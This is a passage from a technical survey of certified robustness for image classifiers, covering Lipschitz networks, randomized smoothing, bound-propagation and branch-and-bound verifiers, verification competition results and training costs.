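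Retuning the baseline sometimes mattered more than distillation. On ImageNet64, CC-IBP originally achieved 19.62% natural and 11.87% certified accuracy. De Palma's version, with a smaller α and a wider last hidden layer, achieved 26.41% and 13.56%. Distillation then added 2.2 points of natural accuracy and 0.6 points of certified accuracy.

Melis and colleagues didn't tune CC-Dist as thoroughly as AD-CERT. Most of their other baselines come from CTBENCH, whose results are generally stronger than those in the original publications, but in the shared setup CC-Dist had to use the teacher and settings chosen for AD-CERT. Since α and the penalty on weight size matched those in De Palma's work, the main difference is the teacher. De Palma had selected his teachers specifically for CC-Dist. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap, though they report a similar trend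 when they varied the teacher.

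## Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing

Every certificate so far has come from a program that follows a region of inputs through the network's layers. A Lipschitz network doesn't need such a program, because its design limits how fast its scores can change as the input changes. The gap between its top two scores on the unperturbed image therefore gives a radius within which the predicted class can't change. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and the size of the majority gives the radius.

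De Palma notes that Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing both work best when the limit is on the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all coordinates. So far, the perturbation radius ε has limited the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any one coordinate.

### How a margin becomes a radius

A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r moves its list of scores by a distance of at most Lr. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate for every ℓp norm. For Euclidean distances, the reasoning is:

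1. A perturbation of length r moves the scores by at most Lr.
2. A margin falls fastest when one of its two scores drops by Lr/√2 and the other rises by the same amount, so it loses at most √2 · Lr.
3. The answer can't change while this loss is below the smallest margin.

certified radius = smallest margin / (√2 · L)

Under the ℓ∞ norm, both scores can move by the full Lr, so 2 replaces √2.

The example network outputs its only margin directly, so the divisor is L. The margin is 2.5 at x = 0 and changes by at most 2 per unit of x, so L = 2 and the certified radius is 2.5/2 = 1.25. The margin reaches zero at exactly this distance.

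Finding the smallest valid L for a deep network is NP-hard, so practitioners use the product of the layers' constants instead. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. In the example network, the spectral norm is √2 for the first layer and √10 for the output layer, whose weights are 1 and −3. ReLU has a constant of 1. The product is 4.47, which shrinks the certified radius to 0.56.

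A large margin doesn't guarantee much robustness unless L is small. Brau and colleagues plot the margins of two networks around a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. Since L holds for all inputs, each certificate takes only one forward pass.

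### Orthogonal layers

Most designs give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. Dividing a weight matrix by its spectral norm achieves this, but the matrix may still shrink vectors in some directions. A signal that loses 10% of its length in each layer has 12% of its original length left after 20 layers, and gradients shrink in the same way. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they only rotate or reflect vectors.

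ReLU also shrinks signals, because it erases negative values. Many Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts neurons in pairs and keeps both values, so (−1, 3) becomes (3, −1). With MaxMin and orthogonal layers, the product of the layer constants is a tight bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, according to *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025).

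There are several ways to keep a weight matrix W orthogonal during training:

- Parseval networks, from 2017, add a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. In practice this only gets W close to orthogonal.
- Other methods compute W from unrestricted parameters θ, using a formula whose result is always orthogonal. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ. Training has to evaluate and differentiate the formula at every update, and for convolutions this usually involves Fourier transforms.
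- Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, start with an orthogonal W and multiply it by another orthogonal matrix at each update.

The multiplier in LipNeXt is the matrix exponential exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A. Updates in large networks are small, so the first three terms of the series, I + A + A²/2, are usually accurate enough. This adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. Small errors build up, so the optimiser replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix once per epoch.

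LipNeXt also has no ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that, for images that wrap around at their edges, a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

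### Training losses for Lipschitz networks

A fixed L makes certificates cheap, but they are useless if the margins are tiny. A natural training loss is the hinge loss,

max(0, √2 · L · ε − margin)

which is zero once the image is certified at radius ε. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the usual radius in this field, the required margin is 0.2.

Cross-entropy needs adjusting for Lipschitz networks because they can't lower it by scaling up all their scores, as ordinary networks can. If all nine margins on a CIFAR-10 image equal 0.2, the image is at the threshold for certification, yet its cross-entropy is 2.12, barely below the 2.30 of random guessing. The usual solution is to divide the scores by a temperature t and subtract an offset from the correct class's score. With t = 0.05 and no offset, the same image's cross-entropy is 0.15. At higher temperatures, the loss continues to favor larger margins,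 which raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers natural accuracy.

GloRo (2021) adds an extra class whose score is the highest score among the classes not predicted, plus √2 · L · ε. A prediction can be certified exactly when it scores higher than the extra class, so ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including the extra one, trains for certification. Lai and colleagues give less weight to images whose margins are already large, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for the rest.

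This limited capacity is the main difficulty. The network's scores can change only slowly as the input changes, but they must separate similar images of different classes. Hu and colleagues note that Lipschitz networks often underfit even CIFAR-100, a small dataset with 100 classes. Maintaining orthogonality also adds computation to each update.

The certificates also depend on computing L correctly. Power iteration, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks found many adversarial examples within that radius.

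### ℓ∞-distance networks and SortNet

Multiplying layer constants works less well for per-coordinate perturbations. A layer's ℓ∞ constant is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron. In the example network, these constants are 1 and 4, so the certified radius is 2.5/(1 × 4) = 0.625. The interval bound 2.5 − 4ε reaches zero at the same radius, because both calculations ignore cancellation between weights.

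Bohang Zhang and colleagues avoided weighted sums altogether in 2021. Each neuron in their ℓ∞-distance network computes

max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

If each input to the neuron changes by at most ε, its output also changes by at most ε, whatever w is. The whole network therefore has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1 without any restriction on its weights, and the certified radius is half the smallest margin.

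These networks are hard to train because the maximum depends on only one input at a time, so only one of a neuron's weights gets a gradient. Training therefore starts with a smoother function, the p-th root of the sum of |xᵢ − wᵢ|^p, then raises p from 8 to 1,000 and switches to the maximum. The certificate is valid only after the switch, because with p = 8 and 3,072 inputs, for example, a neuron's output can change 2.7 times as fast as its inputs.

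The loss also has a large effect on certified accuracy. The original version used a hinge loss. A later version combined scaled cross-entropy, whose weight fades during training, with a hinge loss that stops growing once an image is misclassified. The change raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%.

In SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, each neuron sorts the values |xᵢ + bᵢ| from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. An ℓ∞-distance neuron puts all the weight on the largest value. Spreading the weight lets more parameters receive gradients, but sorting thousands of values in every neuron is slow. To avoid sorting during training, SortNet uses the weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. Dropping each value with probability ρ and taking the maximum of the rest then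 gives the same result on average.

SortNet certifies about 40% of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation radius of 8/255, compared with 35–36% for the best hybrid-trained ReLU networks. At 2/255 it certifies about 57%, well below the ReLU networks' 64–65%.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f, which they call the base classifier. They build a smoothed classifier g that returns the class f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate. If f gives the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

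R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

changes the answer of g. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With two classes, the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The example network classifies x correctly whenever x is below 1.25. When noise with σ = 0.5 is added to x = 0, the result stays below 1.25 with probability 99.38%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9938) = 2.5, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25.

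The proof takes all base classifiers with the same probability p_A at x and finds the one whose top-class probability falls most when x moves. This worst case has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. After a move of length r, it gives the top class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which falls to one half at r = R. The example network has this kind of boundary, so its radius is exact. The theorem holds for any architecture of f, and no larger radius can be certified from the class probabilities alone.

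Smoothing can also be seen as a way of building a Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹ of each smoothed class probability can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, however erratic f is.

### Why the guarantee is statistical

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of each input to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower confidence bound on its probability. They allow a 0.1% chance of error per input, so we would expect up to ten false certificates among 10,000 images.

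The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the confidence bound on p_A is only about 99.993%, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. With 100 copies, the limit is 1.5σ.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f, whose answer may still change after a tiny perturbation. To keep the guarantee, a deployed system must therefore run f on many noisy copies of each input and take a vote. Prediction needs fewer copies than certification, but the classifier may abstain when the vote is close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions within the certified radius by making the vote nearly even.

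Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 64 days, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 of them. Predicting with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

### Training the base classifier

A network trained only on clean images does poorly under heavy noise, so the smoothed classifier's vote is weak. Cohen and colleagues therefore train on noisy images. SmoothAdv, from Salman and colleagues (2019), also attacks the smoothed classifier during training. MACER, from Zhai and colleagues (2020), enlarges the certified radius directly. In the table, k is the number of noisy copies per image and T is the number of attack steps.

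| Method | Training loss | Forward and backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | cross-entropy on a noisy copy of x | 1 |
| SmoothAdv | cross-entropy on noisy copies of an attacked image x′ | k(T + 1) |
| MACER | −log of the correct class's average probability over noisy copies of x, plus a penalty if the estimated radius is below a target | k |

SmoothAdv chooses the adversarial input x′ to lower the average probability of the correct class over all k noisy copies, because the attack targets their vote. With eight copies and ten attack steps, SmoothAdv needs 88 passes per image, while MACER needs eight.

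MACER applies its penalty only to images that the smoothed classifier gets right. It replaces votes with average probabilities because vote counts have no useful gradient. Φ⁻¹ becomes extremely steep as a probability approaches 1, which could destabilise training. The penalty avoids this by ignoring images whose radius already exceeds the target.

These methods change only the base classifier. Certification takes the same number of samples for all three.

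### Results under Euclidean perturbations

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for Lipschitz networks from Hu and colleagues. AOL is an older method with nearly orthogonal layers.

| Network | Generated training images | Natural accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| Lai and colleagues | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
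| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Lai and colleagues | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Generated images help much more than changing the architecture. They add 12 points at radius 108/255 for Lai and colleagues, while the two architectures differ by no more than about 3.5 points at any radius when trained on similar data. Without generated images, AOL is still the best at the largest radius, but it has by far the lowest natural accuracy.

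On ImageNet, the main results are:

| Method | Radius | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, 86 million weights, generated images | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 1 | 57% | 37% |

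Hu and colleagues report a gain of about three points at a radius of 36/255, but over a network trained without generated images. When trained with generated images, the smaller network of Lai and colleagues is only half a point behind. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is eight points higher than that of an earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million weights.

Smoothing still does much better at that radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 37% of images, about 15 points more than LipNeXt in 2026, though the guarantee is only statistical. Smoothing has since improved. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification and certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. Smoothing also has the advantage that it can use any pretrained classifier. Attention layers, by contrast, aren't Lipschitz, and Brau and colleagues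 know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional Lipschitz networks.

### Why results under different norms can't be ranked together

A certified accuracy of 81.7% at 36/255 is not directly comparable to one of 35% at 8/255 when the first radius is Euclidean and the second is per coordinate. The Euclidean attacker may change a single coordinate by 36 brightness steps. The per-coordinate attacker may change each coordinate by at most eight steps, but may do so to all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image at once, which gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, or about 443/255. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so neither result implies the other.

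Euclidean and per-coordinate certificates can be converted into each other, but the results are weak. For an image with 3,072 coordinates, a Euclidean radius covers per-coordinate changes up to that radius divided by √3,072, or about 55. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% at a Euclidean radius of 108/255 therefore also holds for per-coordinate changes of up to 1.95/255. The best hybrid methods achieve much higher certified accuracy at 2/255, but LipNeXt was trained for Euclidean changes. In the other direction, a per-coordinate certificate at 8/255 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 8/255. For an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, even a Euclidean radius of 1 covers per-coordinate changes of only two thirds of a brightness step.

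Bound propagation, by contrast, handles Euclidean perturbations poorly. Mao and colleagues explain that a Euclidean ball of radius 1 can move any single pixel across its whole range. The smallest box around the ball therefore includes every possible image, which makes interval bounds on it meaningless.

A fair comparison needs the same norm and radius. Mao and colleagues make such a comparison for per-coordinate perturbations on CIFAR-10, using results for adaptive randomized smoothing. Lyu and colleagues introduced this method in 2024. It applies noise in several steps, and later steps can depend on the noisy results of earlier ones.

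| Noise level σ | Natural accuracy | Certified, 2/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73.61% | 48.79% | 0.00% |
| 0.50 | 65.47% | 51.98% | 8.96% |
| 1.00 | 49.96% | 40.71% | 14.07% |
| 1.50 | 39.86% | 31.41% | 14.57% |

Adaptive smoothing reaches a certified accuracy of at most 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, with a different noise level for each figure. Plain IBP training reaches 55.99% and 35.28%, and its certificates hold with certainty, while those from smoothing hold only with high probability.

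Much of the gap arises because ordinary smoothing certifies a Euclidean radius, and that radius must be 1.74 to cover changes of 8/255 per coordinate. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, the largest radius it can certify is 0.95, which is consistent with the zero in the first row. More noise makes the required radius attainable, but it also obscures the image, and natural accuracy is below 40% at σ = 1.5.

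## Which verifier certifies which trained network

A Lipschitz network's margin is already a certificate, but the ReLU networks of the earlier sections need a separate verifier, and their certified accuracy can depend heavily on which one is used. One CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 0.62% with interval bounds and 64.41% with a complete verifier.

For each image, a verifier may prove that the network's answer stays correct under every allowed perturbation, find a counterexample (an allowed perturbation that changes the answer), or stop without a result.

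### Incomplete verifiers

Any sound bound from certified training can also certify a finished network. IBP is the cheapest, followed by CROWN-IBP and then full CROWN.

α-CROWN tightens CROWN's bounds by adjusting the lower lines of unstable ReLUs. Take again the network with margin 1.5 − ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(x), whose true minimum is 0.5. If the lower line has slope α, then

margin ≥ 1.5 − (x + 1) + 2αx = 0.5 + (2α − 1)x

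For x between −1 and 1, this is at least 0.5 − |2α − 1|. CROWN keeps α at 0, but α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to raise α to 0.5, where the bound is exact.

DeepZ certifies with zonotopes. RefineZono also starts from a zonotope, then tightens the ranges of some neurons by solving small optimisation problems. On some networks, linear bounds are no tighter than intervals, so it can help to run several verifiers on the same image, since one valid proof is enough to certify it.

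### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) gives the exact minimum margin. It describes each unstable neuron with an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, its output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

These constraints force h to be 0 when a = 0, meaning the neuron is off, and to equal z when a = 1, meaning it is on. A solver searches for the lowest margin that satisfies the constraints for every neuron. In the example network, the lowest margin is 0.5, with a = 1 and x = 1.

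If a could take fractional values, the last two constraints would only require h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line of the linear relaxation. The relaxation therefore differs from the exact problem only in allowing fractional a. Stable neurons don't need a 0/1 variable, and tighter l and u leave fewer unstable neurons, so they make the problem smaller. Even so, general-purpose MIP solvers are practical only for fairly small networks.

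### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers for larger networks use branch and bound, which turns an incomplete verifier into a complete one:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If it is positive, the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise, split the region into two parts and bound each part separately.
3. Discard every part with a positive bound and split the others again.
4. Stop when no parts are left, when an input with a wrong answer turns up, or when time runs out.

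Plain IBP fails on the example network, with a margin bound of −1.5. With splitting, it succeeds after seven bound computations:

| Range of x | Lowest h₁ | Highest h₂ | Margin bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | split |
| [−1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | proved |
| [0, 1] | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | split |
| [0, 0.5] | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | proved |
| [0.5, 1] | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | split |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | proved |
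| [0.75, 1] | 1.75 | 1 | 0.25 | proved |

The four proved ranges cover the interval from −1 to 1, so the network is robust at this input. IBP's bounds are tighter on a short range because the lowest h₁ and the highest h₂ then occur at inputs that are close together.

Splitting the input works well when it has only a few coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image, halving the range of every coordinate once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore usually split unstable neurons into an "off" case and an "on" case. The example network has one unstable neuron, so its proof needs only two cases instead of the four ranges above.

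Each split also adds a condition that the bound should use. In the network from the α-CROWN example, the case where ReLU(x) is on has margin 0.5 + x and requires x ≥ 0. A bound that ignores this condition uses x = −1 and gets −0.5. β-CROWN subtracts β·x from the margin, with β ≥ 0. This cannot raise the margin when x ≥ 0, so the minimum of the new expression is still a valid bound. With β = 1, the expression is 0.5 for every x, which proves this case.

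Three branch-and-bound verifiers account for most recent results in certified training:

- MN-BaB bounds groups of neurons jointly, which rules out some combinations of values that no input can produce.
- OVAL is the framework that De Palma and colleagues use in their work on training.
- αβ-CROWN combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN with cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove impossible solutions from the relaxation. It also switches to MIP for smaller networks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

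### The same networks under three verifiers

CTBENCH shows most clearly how training and verification interact. Mao and colleagues put two adversarial and six certified training methods into one codebase, trained CNN7 with each, and tuned the settings separately for every method, dataset and radius. The main results use one fixed seed, whereas earlier publications typically reported the best result from three random seeds.

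For certification they ran IBP first, then CROWN-IBP on the images that IBP could not certify, and finally MN-BaB on the rest, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 are:

| Training method | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
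| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

IBP and MN-BaB rank the six methods in exactly opposite orders. MTL-IBP is the best method in the table when verified with MN-BaB, but it appears to have failed completely when verified with only interval bounds. The choice of verifier hardly matters for the IBP-trained network, which gains 1.77 points when MN-BaB replaces IBP, compared with 63.79 for MTL-IBP.

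The last column combines PGD with MN-BaB's search for counterexamples, so the gap between the last two columns is the share of images with neither a proof nor a counterexample. This is 11 of the 10,000 test images for IBP training and 328 for MTL-IBP. A perfect verifier could therefore raise certified accuracy by at most 0.11 points for IBP and 3.28 points for MTL-IBP.

### Unstable neurons

Branch and bound splits unstable neurons, so their number is a natural measure of how hard a network is to verify. Counting them exactly is intractable, so Mao and colleagues computed a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they ran 50 random perturbations of each image through the network and counted the neurons that switched between active and inactive. For the upper bound, they counted the neurons whose IBP interval contains zero.

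| Training method | Unstable neurons, lower estimate | Unstable neurons, upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97% | 1.26% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16% | 1.69% |
| TAPS | 1.00% | 1.68% |
| SABR | 1.37% | 2.82% |
| STAPS | 1.32% | 2.64% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53% | 3.42% |

Even if only 1% of its ReLUs are unstable, a hypothetical network with 100,000 ReLUs has 1,000 unstable ones, far too many to check every combination of active and inactive states. Branch and bound usually needs to check only a small fraction of the combinations, because fixing one influential neuron as active or inactive tightens the bounds on many later ones.

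The two estimates are close together for IBP training, so intervals already identify nearly all the stable neurons. For MTL-IBP, the upper estimate is more than twice the lower one. Many of the neurons that intervals cannot prove stable may still be stable, and a tighter bound can prove this without splitting. This helps explain why MN-BaB gains so much on the MTL-IBP network.

The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain how well IBP certifies a network. TAPS and CROWN-IBP training give almost the same upper estimate of that number, but IBP certifies 28.22% of the images for the TAPS network and 49.92% for the CROWN-IBP network. SABR has slightly more unstable neurons than STAPS by either estimate, yet it is much easier to certify with IBP. A count of unstable neurons doesn't measure how much cancelling weights loosen the bounds, but propagation tightness does.

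Adversarially trained networks have more unstable neurons than IBP-trained ones. Müller and colleagues counted 65.5% of neurons as unstable after PGD training, but many of these may only appear unstable because the bounds are loose. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1, a sampling estimate found only about three times as many unstable neurons with EDAC, an adversarial training method, as with IBP.

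### What a time-out means

CTBENCH reports a certified accuracy of "≈0" for its PGD-trained networks, based on ten time-outs per network. If those ten images were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The evidence is better at 2/255, where De Palma's verifier certified 1.2% of 500 images, so the true rate there appears to be close to zero.

A network may be robust on an image even if the verifier fails to prove it. CTBENCH's PGD-trained network at 2/255 has 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, so it should withstand the strongest attacks tried on about seven in ten images.

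Would a different complete verifier have given another answer? On certifiably trained networks it makes almost no difference. Mao and colleagues ran both MN-BaB and OVAL on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

| Radius | Both certify | Only one certifies | Neither certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 6,436 | 15 | 3,549 |
| 8/255 | 3,537 | 9 | 6,454 |

The totals match only the MTL-IBP networks in CTBENCH. If those were the networks tested, MN-BaB certified five images that OVAL missed at 2/255, and OVAL certified ten that MN-BaB missed. Running both would add 0.1 points to the published figure but take much longer. The agreement makes the numbers more credible, but it doesn't independently confirm that the proofs are correct, because the two programs work on the same principles.

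The networks also tend to fail on the same images. At 2/255, none of the six certified-training methods produced a certificate for 2,350 of the test images, and all six did for 4,311. If the failures were independent, the expected counts would be 35 and 507. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically harder, and that ordering the images by difficulty might improve training.

### Verifiers in the original papers

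Published certified accuracies come from very different verifiers. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) use αβ-CROWN and note that recent work used either OVAL or MN-BaB. Earlier papers mostly certified networks with the same bounds used to train them. The entries for DiffAI, IBP, CROWN-IBP, COLT and AdvIBP follow the list by Fan and Li.

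| Training method | Verifier |
|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter (2018) | their own dual bound |
| DiffAI (2018) | DeepZ, or IBP for speed |
| IBP (2018) | IBP |
| CROWN-IBP (2020) | CROWN and IBP |
| COLT (2020) | RefineZono |
| AdvIBP (2021) | IBP |
| IBP with a short ramp-up (2021) | IBP |
| IBP-R (2022) | OVAL |
| SABR (2022) | MN-BaB |
| TAPS and STAPS (2023) | MN-BaB |
| CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP (2023) | OVAL |

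Many papers copied earlier results from the literature instead of certifying the older networks again, which would have taken a lot of computation. This put the older methods at a disadvantage, because their results came from a weaker verifier. For IBP at 2/255, the usual reference was the 52.85% reported by Shi and colleagues. CTBENCH reports 55.99%, which is 3.14 points higher. Its network reaches 54.22% with intervals alone, so more than half of the improvement comes from the verifier and the rest from better training.

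The same problem exaggerates the progress of newer methods. SABR's published 62.84% is ten points higher than the old IBP figure, but the lead shrinks to 7.6 points when both methods are tuned equally carefully and checked with the same verifier. SABR is still clearly better at this radius, though the original figures overstate how much its loss contributes.

Results from OVAL and MN-BaB can reasonably be compared if the time limits are similar, because the two verifiers rarely disagree. Results from IBP and MN-BaB can be compared only for networks whose interval bounds are already tight. In Mao and colleagues' earlier experiments with TAPS, for instance, the two kinds of verifier differed by only 0.34 points on an IBP-trained network at 8/255.

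Fast verifiers are still useful during tuning. Kaulen and colleagues chose promising settings with a sequence of IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, and ran αβ-CROWN only on the finalists. This could discard settings whose robustness only branch and bound can prove, because IBP and CROWN-IBP rank the CTBENCH networks so badly. The search also selected for natural accuracy, which favours less regularised networks and so reduces this risk without removing it. It found better SABR and MTL-IBP networks than CTBENCH had.

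### Verification competitions and recent progress

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and the networks to be verified range from image classifiers to aircraft controllers. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

αβ-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. That year's αβ-CROWN introduced Clip-and-Verify, which removes already proved portions of a subproblem and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons. Its developers reported that this cut the running time by more than half on a set of stability problems from control theory.

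In 2026, αβ-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and PyRAT came third with 2,679. Vibecheck is a new verifier that its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The 2026 competition included a deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, which runs a PGD attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as αβ-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Unsupported networks may explain part of the shortfall, since SuperSimple has results on 17 benchmarks and αβ-CROWN on 24. Still, the contrast suggests that the advantage of recent verifiers comes much more from proofs than from finding attacks.

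Verifiers also return wrong results. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result or missing counterexample for αβ-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum. Such errors are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. The SoundnessBench benchmark therefore includes tasks with planted counterexamples that PGD rarely finds, so a verifier that reports a proof on one of them must be wrong.

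Rounding is another difficulty. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs were slightly outside the allowed limits, so a proof and a counterexample for the same task could both count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the limits exactly. The network's output may miss its condition by up to 0.0001 without a penalty, but a counterexample that does so no longer overturns another tool's proof. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

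The most relevant benchmark for certified training comes from six MTL-IBP networks, half of them with the standard CNN7 and half with a wider version. Before the competition, αβ-CROWN had spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images per network. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks. Adding the time-outs to the certified accuracy gives the highest robust accuracy that each network could have:

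| Dataset and radius | Network | Certified | Timed out | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN7 | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN7 | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

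On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but the wide network may be more robust. Finding out would require a verifier to settle more of the 1,433 images on which αβ-CROWN timed out. At 8/255, time-outs are rare enough that better verifiers could add at most 1.34 points, so any larger gain has to come from training.

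## What training, tuning and certification cost

Besides the time a verifier spends on hard images, a certified network takes time to train and tune. Training time depends on how long each batch of images takes and on the number of epochs (passes over the training data). To tune a method, researchers repeat the whole training run with different settings until they find good ones. A method can be fast in one of these respects and slow in another.

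### Time per batch

Let T be the time an ordinary training step takes on one batch, with a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradients. Let M be the total number of attack steps per batch, including restarts, so ten steps with three restarts give M = 30. In their benchmark, Mao and colleagues estimate the time per batch as follows:

| Training method | Time per batch | What takes the time |
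|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | T | one forward and one backward pass |
| PGD | (M + 1)T | the attack, then a training step on the attacked images |
| IBP | 2T | lower and upper bounds |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4T | IBP, then a backward bounding pass |
| SABR | (M + 2)T | the attack that places the box, then IBP |
| MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | the attack and IBP |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) | IBP on the first part of the network, attacks on the second |
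| STAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) + (M + 1)T | the same as TAPS, plus an attack on the image |

MTL-IBP should probably take one T more to train than SABR, because it trains on the attacked images as well as on the bounds, while SABR uses its attack only to place the box.

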